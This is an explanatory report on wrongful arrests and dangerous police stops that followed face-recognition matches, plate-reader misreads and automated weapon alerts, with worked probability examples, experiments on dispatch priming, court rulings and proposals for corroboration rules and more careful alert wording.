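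In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the physical description of the woman in the surveillance footage. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the search used the photograph on the fake card instead of the footage. If so, even a correct match would have identified only the woman pictured on the card, who may not have been the woman carrying it. Lipps also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo did not think the result was enough on its own to bring charges, and that Fargo's police had no policy or training on face recognition. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

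### Signs that police had the wrong person

In other cases on the ACLU's list, police also missed or ignored facts that should have made them doubt the match.

| Person arrested | Where and when | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Tattoos covered his arms, unlike the suspect's |
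| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland, 2022 | He said he had been at his sister-in-law's house |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, 2022 | He said he had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | He lived more than 300 miles from the crime |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

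A reviewer who compares two faces can't see most of these differences. New York's series of face reviewers, for instance, would do little to catch a mistake about height. The detective has to compare the whole person with the footage and the witnesses' descriptions.

Accounts of the Parks case differ slightly. Yu and Wessler write that police did not wait for the DNA and fingerprint results, while The Washington Post reports that police arrested him even though the evidence clearly pointed to another potential suspect. The Post found no sign that the other man had been charged. The town of Woodbridge paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. His case shows that a false match may also lead police to stop looking for the person who committed the crime.

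Even a witness who knows the suspect adds little if police have already told him what answer they expect. In Sawyer's case, a probation officer who knew him identified him as the man who had attacked a bus driver, but The Post reports that police had pressured the officer into it. The probation officer apologised and withdrew the statement after Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him.

Police arrested Reid beside an interstate the day after Thanksgiving, while he was driving to his mother's home (Fortune, 2023). He spent several days in jail trying to work out how he could be a suspect in a state he had never visited.

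In Dillon's case, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. A search of number-plate records did not find his car near the restaurant. His lawyers allege that police left all this out of the warrant application. Plate cameras miss many cars, so one search without a hit proves little, but it is better evidence about a regular customer, whose car would have had many chances to pass a camera.

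Facial recognition software identified Jason Vernau correctly, so he is not on the ACLU's list. In July 2024, Miami police accused him of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque at a Truist branch, and he spent three days in jail. He had actually cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque there that day, and a bank investigator had given police the wrong clip. His lawyer said that police did not check the time of the transaction or Vernau's accounts.

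Vernau's case shows why corroborating evidence has to connect the suspect with the crime as well as with the photograph. Evidence that he had visited the bank would have supported the match, but it would not have shown whether he committed the fraud.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

To find out how often police skipped corroboration, The Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, usually against their own policies.

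That is about two-thirds of the departments with usable records, not two-thirds of their arrests, since one careless arrest would be enough to put a department among the 15. The 23 were also not a random sample, and departments that kept good records and agreed to share them may have been more careful than the rest.

An arrest without corroboration can also be correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made arrests in four cases without corroborating the face match. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when The Post published its findings.

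Nobody can calculate an error rate from the fourteen names on the ACLU's list, because the number of arrests that have followed face searches is unknown. Fourteen mistakes would be 1.4 percent of 1,000 arrests, but only 0.014 percent of 100,000. The face recognition company Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its product, but that figure doesn't show how many searches they run or how many lead to arrests.

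The count of fourteen is also too low. In all but seven states, no law explicitly requires police or prosecutors to disclose a face search, so an innocent defendant may never learn why police suspected him. The list omits Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. It also omits a 38-year-old man whom Jacksonville police arrested, called "Nick" in Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026).

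The known cases are also a skewed sample, because nobody hears of a false match that a detective drops after checking an alibi. The lack of corroboration in every known case therefore doesn't prove that police usually fail to look for it, though it does suggest that looking for it prevents wrongful arrests.

Seven of the eight people in The Post's count were Black. This fits the higher false match rates that some algorithms have for Black faces, but the count is not enough to distinguish the effect of the software from the effects of who is in the gallery and whom police search for. Yu and Wessler note that several of the more recent cases involve white people.

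### Why a lineup adds little after a face search

Police often try to confirm a match by showing a witness a lineup that includes the suspect's photograph. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups that a face search had tainted. Mistaken witnesses were a problem long before this software, and they figure in 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. A face search makes the problem worse because of how it selects the suspect.

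In an ordinary lineup, police suspect a man because of something other than his looks, such as a tip. They show a witness his photograph with those of five fillers, people they know to be innocent. Suppose the witness picks the robber 60 percent of the time if he is in the lineup. If he isn't, the witness still picks somebody 60 percent of the time, with these mistakes spread evenly across the six photographs. An innocent suspect then has a 10 percent chance of being picked, so the likelihood ratio for a pick of the suspect is 60 ÷ 10, or 6.

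After a face search, an innocent suspect is in the lineup because he looks like the robber. If police choose fillers who fit a general description, such as a bearded man in his twenties, the suspect will usually resemble the robber more than they do. Suppose five out of six mistaken picks now fall on him. His chance of being picked rises to 50 percent, and the likelihood ratio drops to 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.

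The detective's reviewed match has odds of about 0.97 to 1 of being right. The two kinds of lineup change those odds as follows:

ordinary lineup: 0.97 × 6 = 5.8, or a probability of 85 percent

lineup after a face search: 0.97 × 1.2 = 1.16, or a probability of 54 percent

Under the invented harm figures used earlier, confronting someone with guns drawn was justified only above a 75 percent probability. A detective who treated the pick as ordinary evidence would think the case had passed that level, even though the man was almost as likely to be innocent as guilty.

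The ratios of 6 and 1.2 are assumptions. The real figures depend on the witness's memory, the fillers and how closely the suspect resembles the culprit. Whatever the exact figures, the ratio drops because the software selects a face for its resemblance to the culprit and the witness then judges the same resemblance. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told The Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell the two apart, and that witnesses will of course pick that person.

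A witness knows things that a blurred image doesn't show, so a careful lineup can still be worth holding. Police could choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. If that spread the mistakes evenly again but made the robber harder to recognise, so that witnesses picked him only 45 percent of the time, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability 81 percent. Police would have to rule out the next people on the software's candidate list before using them as fillers, because one of them could be the robber.

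The person running the lineup should also not know which photograph shows the suspect. In Gatlin's case, detectives brought in a third officer as an impartial administrator, but the judge found that Welle interfered by suggesting which picture was the suspect's.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on looks

Evidence about location, money or physical traces can change the odds far more than another comparison of faces. Suppose records show that the matched man's phone was at the shop during the robbery. If 75 percent of robbers and 1.5 percent of falsely matched men would have such records, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the chance that he is the robber rises from about 50 percent to 98 percent.

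Evidence against the match matters just as much. False matches can come from anywhere the gallery covers, while robbers probably tend to live fairly near the shops they rob. Suppose half of falsely matched men live more than 300 miles from the shop, but only 5 percent of robbers do. Learning that the matched man lives that far away multiplies the odds that he is the robber by 0.1, which cuts the probability to 9 percent. The effect would be smaller for bank fraud, because some fraudsters travel.

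| Added to the invented reviewed match | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 49% |
| Second look at the faces by someone who knows the first verdict | 1.09 | 51% |
| Lineup pick after a face search | 1.2 | 54% |
| Lineup pick with equally similar fillers | 4.5 | 81% |
| Ordinary lineup pick | 6 | 85% |
| Phone at the shop during the robbery | 50 | 98% |
| Home more than 300 miles away | 0.1 | 9% |

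Police in the United States usually need a warrant for phone location records. They can begin with checks that don't require one, such as asking the suspect's employer whether he was at work, looking at public social media posts or comparing his height with that of the person in the footage.

The main objection to requiring corroboration is that some guilty people will go free. After one reviewer checks the results of 100 hypothetical searches, the detective has about 49 true matches and 50 false ones. Suppose police find independent evidence against 60 percent of the robbers and misleading evidence against 2 percent of the innocent men. They would then arrest about 29 robbers and one innocent man. Without the corroboration rule, they would arrest about 20 more robbers and 49 more innocent men.

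Louis Kelly, the prosecutor in Florence, told The Post that officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods". Common sense is a reasonable guide to which leads deserve attention, but most of the officers in these cases had looked at a picture and honestly thought it showed their suspect. Under a corroboration rule, police can still investigate the other 20 robbers.

### Whether police or the software is at fault

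The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office oversees a face recognition system that agencies across Florida use. After Dillon sued, the office said it had trained officers properly and that any officer who made an arrest based on a search result alone was solely liable. "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'," it added in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

The Post judged that basic police work before the arrests could probably have cleared most of the eight people it counted. Vernau's arrest would have happened even with perfect software. Police also credit face recognition with helping to solve difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators also gathered phone location data and social media posts in that inquiry, which produced more than 1,200 convictions. That total doesn't show how many suspects the software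 found or how often it was wrong, but the inquiry does show that investigators can use a face search without relying on it alone.

But the software and the agencies that run it also shape what officers believe. Dillon's suit alleges that the system reported "a 93% match" from poor surveillance images. If so, the officer saw a number that looked like a probability of guilt, whatever his training had taught him about the word "match". The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the same case alleges that the system was allowed to "stand in for an investigation". In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system reported a "100% match" before police arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

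A supplier can prevent some of these mistakes more easily than a detective can, by making the software reject a face half hidden by a mask and removing percentages that officers are likely to misread. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Post that nobody had independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of candidates. Until someone does, a supplier has little basis for assuming that officers will catch the software's errors. An officer who seeks a warrant without other evidence is still responsible for that decision, but the supplier isn't blameless just because the officer had the last chance to stop the mistake.

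### Why "investigative lead only" was not enough

Police in St. Louis and Florence had policies stating that a face match was only a lead, and Pinellas County says its training made the same point. The warnings failed partly because they prohibited relying on the match alone but didn't specify what else an officer needed. An officer could feel he had complied after looking at the photographs himself or having a witness pick the suspect from a lineup. Dillon's warrant rested on a face search and a restaurant employee's choice from a lineup, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

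The warnings also disappeared as cases moved forward. In Maryland, a face search was described as somebody having "recognized" the suspect. The complaint against Gatlin said that he "has been identified", and one in Kentucky credited "investigatory tools". A judge reading this has no reason to ask about image quality or the other candidates. The Post found police reports that went further. One called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said the software had helped police identify a thief "immediately and unquestionably".

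Finally, an officer who ignored the warning often faced no obstacle. A supervisor or prosecutor could have refused to proceed without independent evidence, but a notice printed on a match report cannot stop a warrant application. If Lipps's allegation about West Fargo is correct, some officers understood that the result was too weak, but their caution did not protect her because another department went ahead.

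### Rules in Detroit, Indiana and Kentucky

Detroit now has a stricter rule because police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The footage was poorly lit, the thief's hat hid part of his face and he never looked directly at the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state, picked Williams from hundreds of photographs the software had returned. In a deposition, she said she had "loved" the thickness of the man's lips and cheeks and the growth pattern of his facial hair.

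In a settlement announced in June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must gather independent evidence before seeking an arrest warrant for someone found by face search. A lineup pick doesn't count. This rule closes the gap left by the "lead only" warnings and is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a tainted lineup raised the probability by only five points. Detroit police arrested three of the fourteen people on the ACLU's list, all before the settlement, which is encouraging, but the list is too incomplete to show that the rule has worked.

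Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. A police chief cannot drop a statute as easily as a department policy.

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit brought the issue before a federal judge in Kentucky. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, and Florence detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. Uniting Now's *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026) reports that the software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one result had to be wrong. The suit alleges that Kilmer settled on Osorio without further investigation, although Osorio's hair, head shape and features differed from the suspect's.

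Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and took him to Kentucky. He spent more than two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he proved he was at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime.

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

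The ruling gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence and to disclose a face search, because they may have to pay damages if they don't. But it came at an early stage, when a judge generally assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still win. The decision doesn't bind judges elsewhere, and it concerned a match with no corroboration. A detective with a match and a tainted lineup could argue that his case is different, whereas Detroit's rule would stop him from seeking the warrant.

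Hiding a face search can also damage a case against someone who may be guilty. In an Ohio murder case, police applied for a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert without telling the judge about a face search. They found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. A trial judge excluded the evidence because of the omission, and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

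Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes intervening earlier, by requiring a warrant before police use face recognition. A judge could then refuse a search based on a very poor image, but an approved search with a good image can still return a lookalike, so police would also need corroboration. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology. Police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got around local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to the summary of The Post's investigation in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. A corroboration rule is harder to evade this way if it applies to every arrest warrant application, regardless of which agency ran the search.

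## Telling officers what is known before they arrive

Officers answering a fast alert depend on what a dispatcher tells them or what appears on a screen, and they often aren't told about existing doubts over the alert.

### How doubt drops out

In July 2009, a woman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called 911 about two men forcing open a front door. Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, followed her words through the recordings. The woman said she didn't know what was happening, mentioned that the men had suitcases and twice suggested that they might live there. The call-taker asked whether they might have been breaking in. She said she had no idea, but he went on to ask which apartment they "broke into". A dispatcher then sent officers to "a possible B and E [breaking and entering] in progress" and told them that two suspects had barged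 into the home and had suitcases.

One of the men was Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard professor whose own front door had jammed. The sergeant who responded drove the wrong way down a one-way street and arrested Gates after a heated exchange. The radio call had included the word "possible" but left out the reasons for it. The suitcases had suggested to the caller that the men lived there, but over the radio they sounded like something burglars would carry.

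Gillooly, who has worked as a 911 call-taker, gives several explanations: dispatch software makes the call-taker choose an incident type from a fixed list, radio messages have to be short, and call-takers fear understating a danger more than overstating it. The same pressures apply to automated alerts. If the list has no entry for an object that may be a gun, the call-taker will probably choose the entry for an armed person. The Doritos alert in Maryland likewise reached the officer as a report of a person "with a weapon".

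Failing to tell officers about a caller's doubts can be fatal. In 2014, a man in Cleveland reported someone with a gun in a park, but said the person was probably a juvenile and the gun "probably fake". The dispatcher did not pass this on. Within seconds of arriving, an officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had been playing with an airsoft pistol.

Gillooly later studied more than 20,000 calls handled by 31 call-takers in southeast Michigan. Some call-takers habitually gave the same kind of call a higher priority than their colleagues did. As far as she could tell, their calls were no more dangerous, so she could separate the effect of their habits from the effect of the danger. When a call-taker had rated a mental health or assault call as high priority, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to do the same, according to a summary by the Council on Criminal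 Justice (2024). The call-taker's rating therefore still influenced officers after they had first seen the scene, although the study measured only how they classified calls, not whether they used force.

### Taylor's simulator experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested whether a dispatcher's message changes an officer's decision to shoot. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* describes his experiment with 306 serving officers. They came from 18 agencies in two states and had an average of 11 years' experience, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

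In one experiment, each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a screen and heard a call about a possible trespasser, a man peering into the windows of a house. A third of them heard nothing more, a third heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and a third heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. A man matching the description then appeared on the screen with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled out either a phone or a handgun and pointed it at the officer. The University of Colorado Denver published the main results in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020).

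| Update on the way | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| Appeared to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on only about 50 officers. The 34-point difference between the gun update and no update could plausibly be as small as 16 points or as large as 52, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

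The experiment shows how strongly one sentence can affect an officer's reading of the same movement. The gun update said only that the man "appeared" to be holding a gun, so adding "appears" or "possible" to a message is evidently not enough to prevent this effect. The 62 percent is not the share of false gun reports that would end in a shooting, because every officer faced a man who suddenly pointed something at them, which most people don't do, and the officers could not take cover and wait.

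*Virtual reality for law enforcement training* (Potts, Hawken and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller test in which 77 conference volunteers used a headset and a controller gun. A warning message made no significant difference to their responses, but only about half of them worked in law enforcement, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac found a smaller effect in a computer task. They showed 51 officers and 102 students photographs of men holding guns or harmless objects and gave them 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the photographs, participants read that the man was armed. They had been told that this warning would usually but not always be correct, and it was correct 75 percent of the time.

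Participants made fewer errors when the warning was correct and more when it was false. They failed to shoot 15.9 percent of armed men after a warning and 22 percent without one. They shot 20.2 percent of unarmed men after a false warning and 14.7 percent without one. Officers made fewer mistakes than students overall, but the warning did not affect the two groups in clearly different ways. Warnings therefore still influence people who know they may be wrong. Knowing this may weaken the influence, but comparing these results with Taylor's can't show whether it does, because pressing a button at a photograph is too different from using Taylor's simulator.

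In these experiments, Johnson and colleagues found that race did not significantly affect the decision to shoot once participants had a description of the man. A preliminary simulator study, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020), similarly found that the threat in the dispatch message mattered more than the suspect's race. False alerts can still harm one group more than another if the system flags its members more often.

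None of these experiments tested a correction, in which officers first hear about a gun and then hear that there isn't one. Taylor's phone update lowered the rate of mistaken shootings from 28 to 6 percent, so a late message can help, but those officers had not been expecting a gun. Taylor argues that people keep their first interpretation of an event even after they receive better information. If so, a correction would undo only part of the damage, which is a reason to get the first message right.

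A gunshot alert may likewise have led the Chicago officer who fired at a boy with fireworks in 2024 to expect a gun.

### Two plate checks that officers skipped

Stops based on number-plate readers are the best-documented cases, because officers can usually look up the right answer in a record. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, described one in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). Late one night, a plate reader in a San Francisco patrol car misread one digit on Denise Green's plate and flagged her car as stolen. The photograph was blurry and too dark to read, according to Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules*. The officer with the reader couldn't make the stop himself, so he radioed the misread number to dispatch, without checking the plate by eye.

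The plate number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw her pass, did not notice her plate differed by a digit, and called for backup. Officers pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They held her for up to 20 minutes before someone ran her real plate number.

A thief might have moved the truck's plates to a Lexus, so the mismatch between the cars was not conclusive. The officers could have settled the question by reading the plate, but neither did. If the radio message had included the words "plate not confirmed", Kim would have known that the check still had to be done.

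In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, mistakenly stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving with her sister, daughter and nieces, after a scanner matched her plate to a stolen vehicle. The scanner had read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, and Gilliam's car was a Dodge with Colorado plates. Officers ordered the family onto the ground and kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes, according to PBS's *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*. They handcuffed Gilliam and some of the girls.

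Officers could have caught the mistake before anyone drew a gun by comparing the state and type of vehicle in the record with the car in front of them. They had another chance to catch it during the stop. According to Gilliam's lawsuit, quoted by Atlanta Black Star, she repeatedly asked to show them her registration, but they didn't let her. The lawsuit was settled for $1.9 million more than three years after the stop, CBS News reported.

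Both kinds of mistake are still common, as the 2025 figures from Los Angeles and the misreads in Roseville show. If the message gave the plate's state, the listed vehicle's make and colour, and the age of the record, officers could catch many of these errors while still in their car.

### What courts require before a gunpoint stop

Even a correct alert about a stolen car doesn't by itself justify drawing guns. The leading ruling on this is the Ninth Circuit's *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024). In June 2019, a police sergeant looking for a stolen limousine noticed Hasmik Chinaryan driving a similar one, a black Suburban. A records check matched her plate to a Dodge Ram, because the state had issued her husband the wrong plates. Thieves often switch plates, so the sergeant suspected that the car was stolen.

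He followed her for about ten minutes, and she obeyed every traffic law. About a dozen officers and a helicopter then took part in the stop. They made Chinaryan lie face down in the road and pointed a rifle and a shotgun towards her teenage daughter and a friend. The officers soon found that the registered plate differed from hers by one digit, but kept all three in handcuffs for about nine more minutes.

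Chinaryan accepted that the officers had reasonable suspicion for an ordinary stop. The court held that suspicion of car theft did not justify these tactics without some need specific to the case. Judges weigh how serious the crime is, whether the suspects pose an immediate threat, and whether they are resisting or trying to escape. Specific information that someone in the car is armed, or a link to a violent crime that had just happened, would help justify them. Officers must also consider gentler methods. Los Angeles police already had one, in which officers take cover behind their car doors and order people out with their guns holstered.

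The officers argued that they had specific information that they were stopping the right people. The court replied that even if this was true, it affected only whether the officers could investigate, because it did not make the people in the car any more likely to be armed. A more accurate plate reader would therefore not make gunpoint stops lawful. The message to officers needs to separate how sure police are that the car is stolen from any evidence that its driver is dangerous. For most plate alerts, police have no such evidence about the driver.

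The court said a jury could still find such a stop reasonable, and it sent the claims against the individual officers back for trial. A jury had already rejected the claims against the city. The ruling binds courts only in the western states. The San Francisco Police Department's *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops* warns officers that they could be personally liable for using such tactics without a reason to think the occupants are armed or otherwise dangerous.

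### Officers who read the alert themselves

Live face recognition in London bypasses the dispatcher by sending the camera image and the watchlist photograph directly to nearby officers' devices. But officers can still treat a possible match as an established identity. The system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers held him for 30 minutes despite his identity documents, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

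Comparing the photographs again was unlikely to help, because brothers can look alike to people as well as to software. Documents are better evidence, but brothers often share a surname, so a hurried check could seem to confirm the match. An officer would need to compare the first name and date of birth with the watchlist entry, and treat a difference as a strong reason to let the man go.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, of Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to declare the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition cameras unlawful. They lost on 21 April 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the court rejected their argument that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where, when and against whom to use the technology, and found that the policy complied with the rights to private life, free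 expression and assembly. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants intended to appeal.

In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court of Justice describes the case as a challenge to the live facial recognition policy, so the judgment offers little guidance on what officers should do when someone they have stopped produces documents in another name. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the claimants' narrowly framed challenge left significant questions unanswered.

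American immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a name and immigration record. Those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

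404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that agents scanned a detained woman's face during an immigration raid and got two different names, both wrong, according to testimony from a border official. The case contradicts the claim by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that the app's result is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status.

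The size of the databases makes such errors more likely. Even at the London cameras' rate of about one false match per five billion comparisons, a search of all 1.2 billion images would return a false match about one time in five. The app's rate could be higher, because a hand-held photograph of a frightened person may well be worse than one from London's fixed cameras, or lower, because the app may search only part of the collection. Even a correct name establishes someone's status only if the record is complete and up to date.

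EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) calls ICE's reliance on the face-matching app "dangerously reckless". It quotes the Department of Homeland Security's most recent known policy, which said agents may not use a face match as the "sole basis" for enforcement. Agents who believe a match is definitive have no reason to look at a birth certificate that contradicts it.

A version of the app for local police reportedly gives officers even less information. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) reports that this version shows no detailed information about the person and only tells the officer to release them or contact ICE. An officer who receives only an instruction can't tell whether it is based on a clear match, a doubtful one or an old record. It is unclear whether any police department uses this version, which is no longer in Google's app store.

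### Whether to warn officers of the worst

Many dispatchers and officers think it is safer to pass on the worst possibility. An officer who isn't expecting a gun may be killed by one, but an officer who was warned of a gun can in principle hold fire on seeing that it is a phone. *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes* (Frayne and Clawson, 2023), written for emergency dispatchers, supports routinely telling officers about weapons.

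The experiments partly support this. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, a warning reduced failures to shoot armed men. In Taylor's simulator, every officer shot the man with the gun, but Taylor noticed that those who expected a phone fired much later, though he did not report measurements of the delay. Even a short delay could get an officer killed. A dispatcher who knows about a possible gun should therefore mention it.

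Whether to tell officers that a person definitely has a gun depends on how often the alerts are right. In the invented schools, 11 percent of the alerts that pass a reviewer concern real guns, and the rest concern harmless objects. Suppose officers answer 100 of these alerts, and an unqualified warning that the person is armed changes their decisions as much as it did in the study by Johnson and colleagues. They would correctly shoot 0.7 more of the 11 armed people and wrongly shoot about five more of the 89 unarmed people.

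If 75 of the 100 warnings were right, as in the experiment, officers would correctly shoot 4.6 more armed people and wrongly shoot 1.4 more unarmed ones. These rates come from a fast computer game and are far too high for real encounters. But the comparison shows that a warning worth giving when a report is reliable can do more harm than good when it isn't.

To mention a possible gun without overstating it, a message needs to give the source, what the camera or witness saw, what somebody has checked and what is still unknown. Officers who hear this can still approach from cover and keep their distance, which protects them from a real gun and gives them time to recognise a phone. Taylor recommends tactics that create this time. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)* describes a course that trains Chicago officers to question their first assumptions under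 stress.

Changes to dispatch software could also help. Gillooly proposes a box that the call-taker ticks when a caller is very uncertain about a high-priority incident. For an automated alert, the software could automatically fill in the source and the reviewer's answer, so nobody has to remember them.

### A grading system from the alarm industry

Companies that monitor burglar alarms already have a shared way to tell police how much they know. Their American trade body, The Monitoring Association, began work on a standard called AVS-01 in 2020, and the American National Standards Institute accredited it in January 2023 (SDM, *TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Standard Obtains ANSI Accreditation*, 2023). Staff at a monitoring centre combine what they learn while checking an alarm with data they already hold, then assign the alarm one of five levels (The Monitoring Association, *TMA-AVS-01 Standard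 for Public Safety*). Parks's *Industry Turns to Technology* gives the wording of the top three levels.

| Level | What the monitoring centre reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | No call to police |
| 1 | Call to police with little or no further information |
| 2 | A person is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent |
| 3 | Confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | Confirmed threat to life |

The levels are useful because each one depends on what staff have established. Video of somebody in a warehouse at night is level 2, however suspicious he looks, until staff have evidence of what he is doing. The call-taker in the Gates case had no such category, and a level 2 report would have described the situation accurately.

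The scale does not suit weapon alerts, because it combines how serious a threat is with how well staff have confirmed it. An object that may be a gun is a possible but unconfirmed threat to life, so calling it level 4 would be false. Level 2 would be accurate, but a dispatcher might then send officers too slowly, and officers might come to ignore low grades, as the students did with yellow alarms. A police version should rate seriousness and confirmation separately, so that a dispatcher could report a serious but unconfirmed threat and send officers quickly without telling them that somebody has a gun.

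### Two messages about the same alert

Suppose a camera at one of the invented schools flags a student outside the gym. A reviewer watches the video and can't tell whether he is holding a pistol or a phone. A dispatcher in a hurry might say:

> Person with a gun at the high school gym entrance. Male, grey hoodie.

A better message would be:

> Camera alert at the high school gym entrance, no witness. Male, grey hoodie, holding a dark object, could be a handgun or a phone. Reviewer watched the video and couldn't tell. No reports of shots or threats. School staff are checking live video now.

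The second message takes about 13 seconds longer to say. It starts with the source because the first thing officers hear is likely to shape how they understand the rest. It includes a harmless possibility as well as the gun, since "possible gun" alone would leave them picturing only a gun. It also tells them that somebody is still checking, so they can listen for an update and ask for one if it doesn't come.

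If the reviewer clearly sees a pistol, or a teacher reports a threat, the dispatcher should say so at once. Officers will take "couldn't tell" seriously only if dispatchers use it only when the reviewer couldn't tell. The wording also needs testing in a simulator like Taylor's, because his results show that officers may react to the word "handgun" and discount the words around it.

The same approach would have produced a very different call about Denise Green:

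> A plate reader raised this alert, and nobody has confirmed the plate by eye. The number it read belongs to a stolen grey GMC truck, but this car is a burgundy Lexus. We don't know anything about weapons. Read the plate before you stop the car.

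## Cancelling an alert and controlling who may call police

Careful wording cannot help if officers are on their way to an alert that somebody has already found to be false, as happened with the Doritos alert in Maryland.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four football players were sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, eating Doritos while they waited for a ride home. Omnilert's software flagged an object that one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding as a possible gun, and the company's reviewers passed the alert on.

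According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the school system's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works with the schools had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, safety staff either validate an alert and notify police, or cancel it with no further action, so nobody should have acted on this alert after 7:06.

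At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

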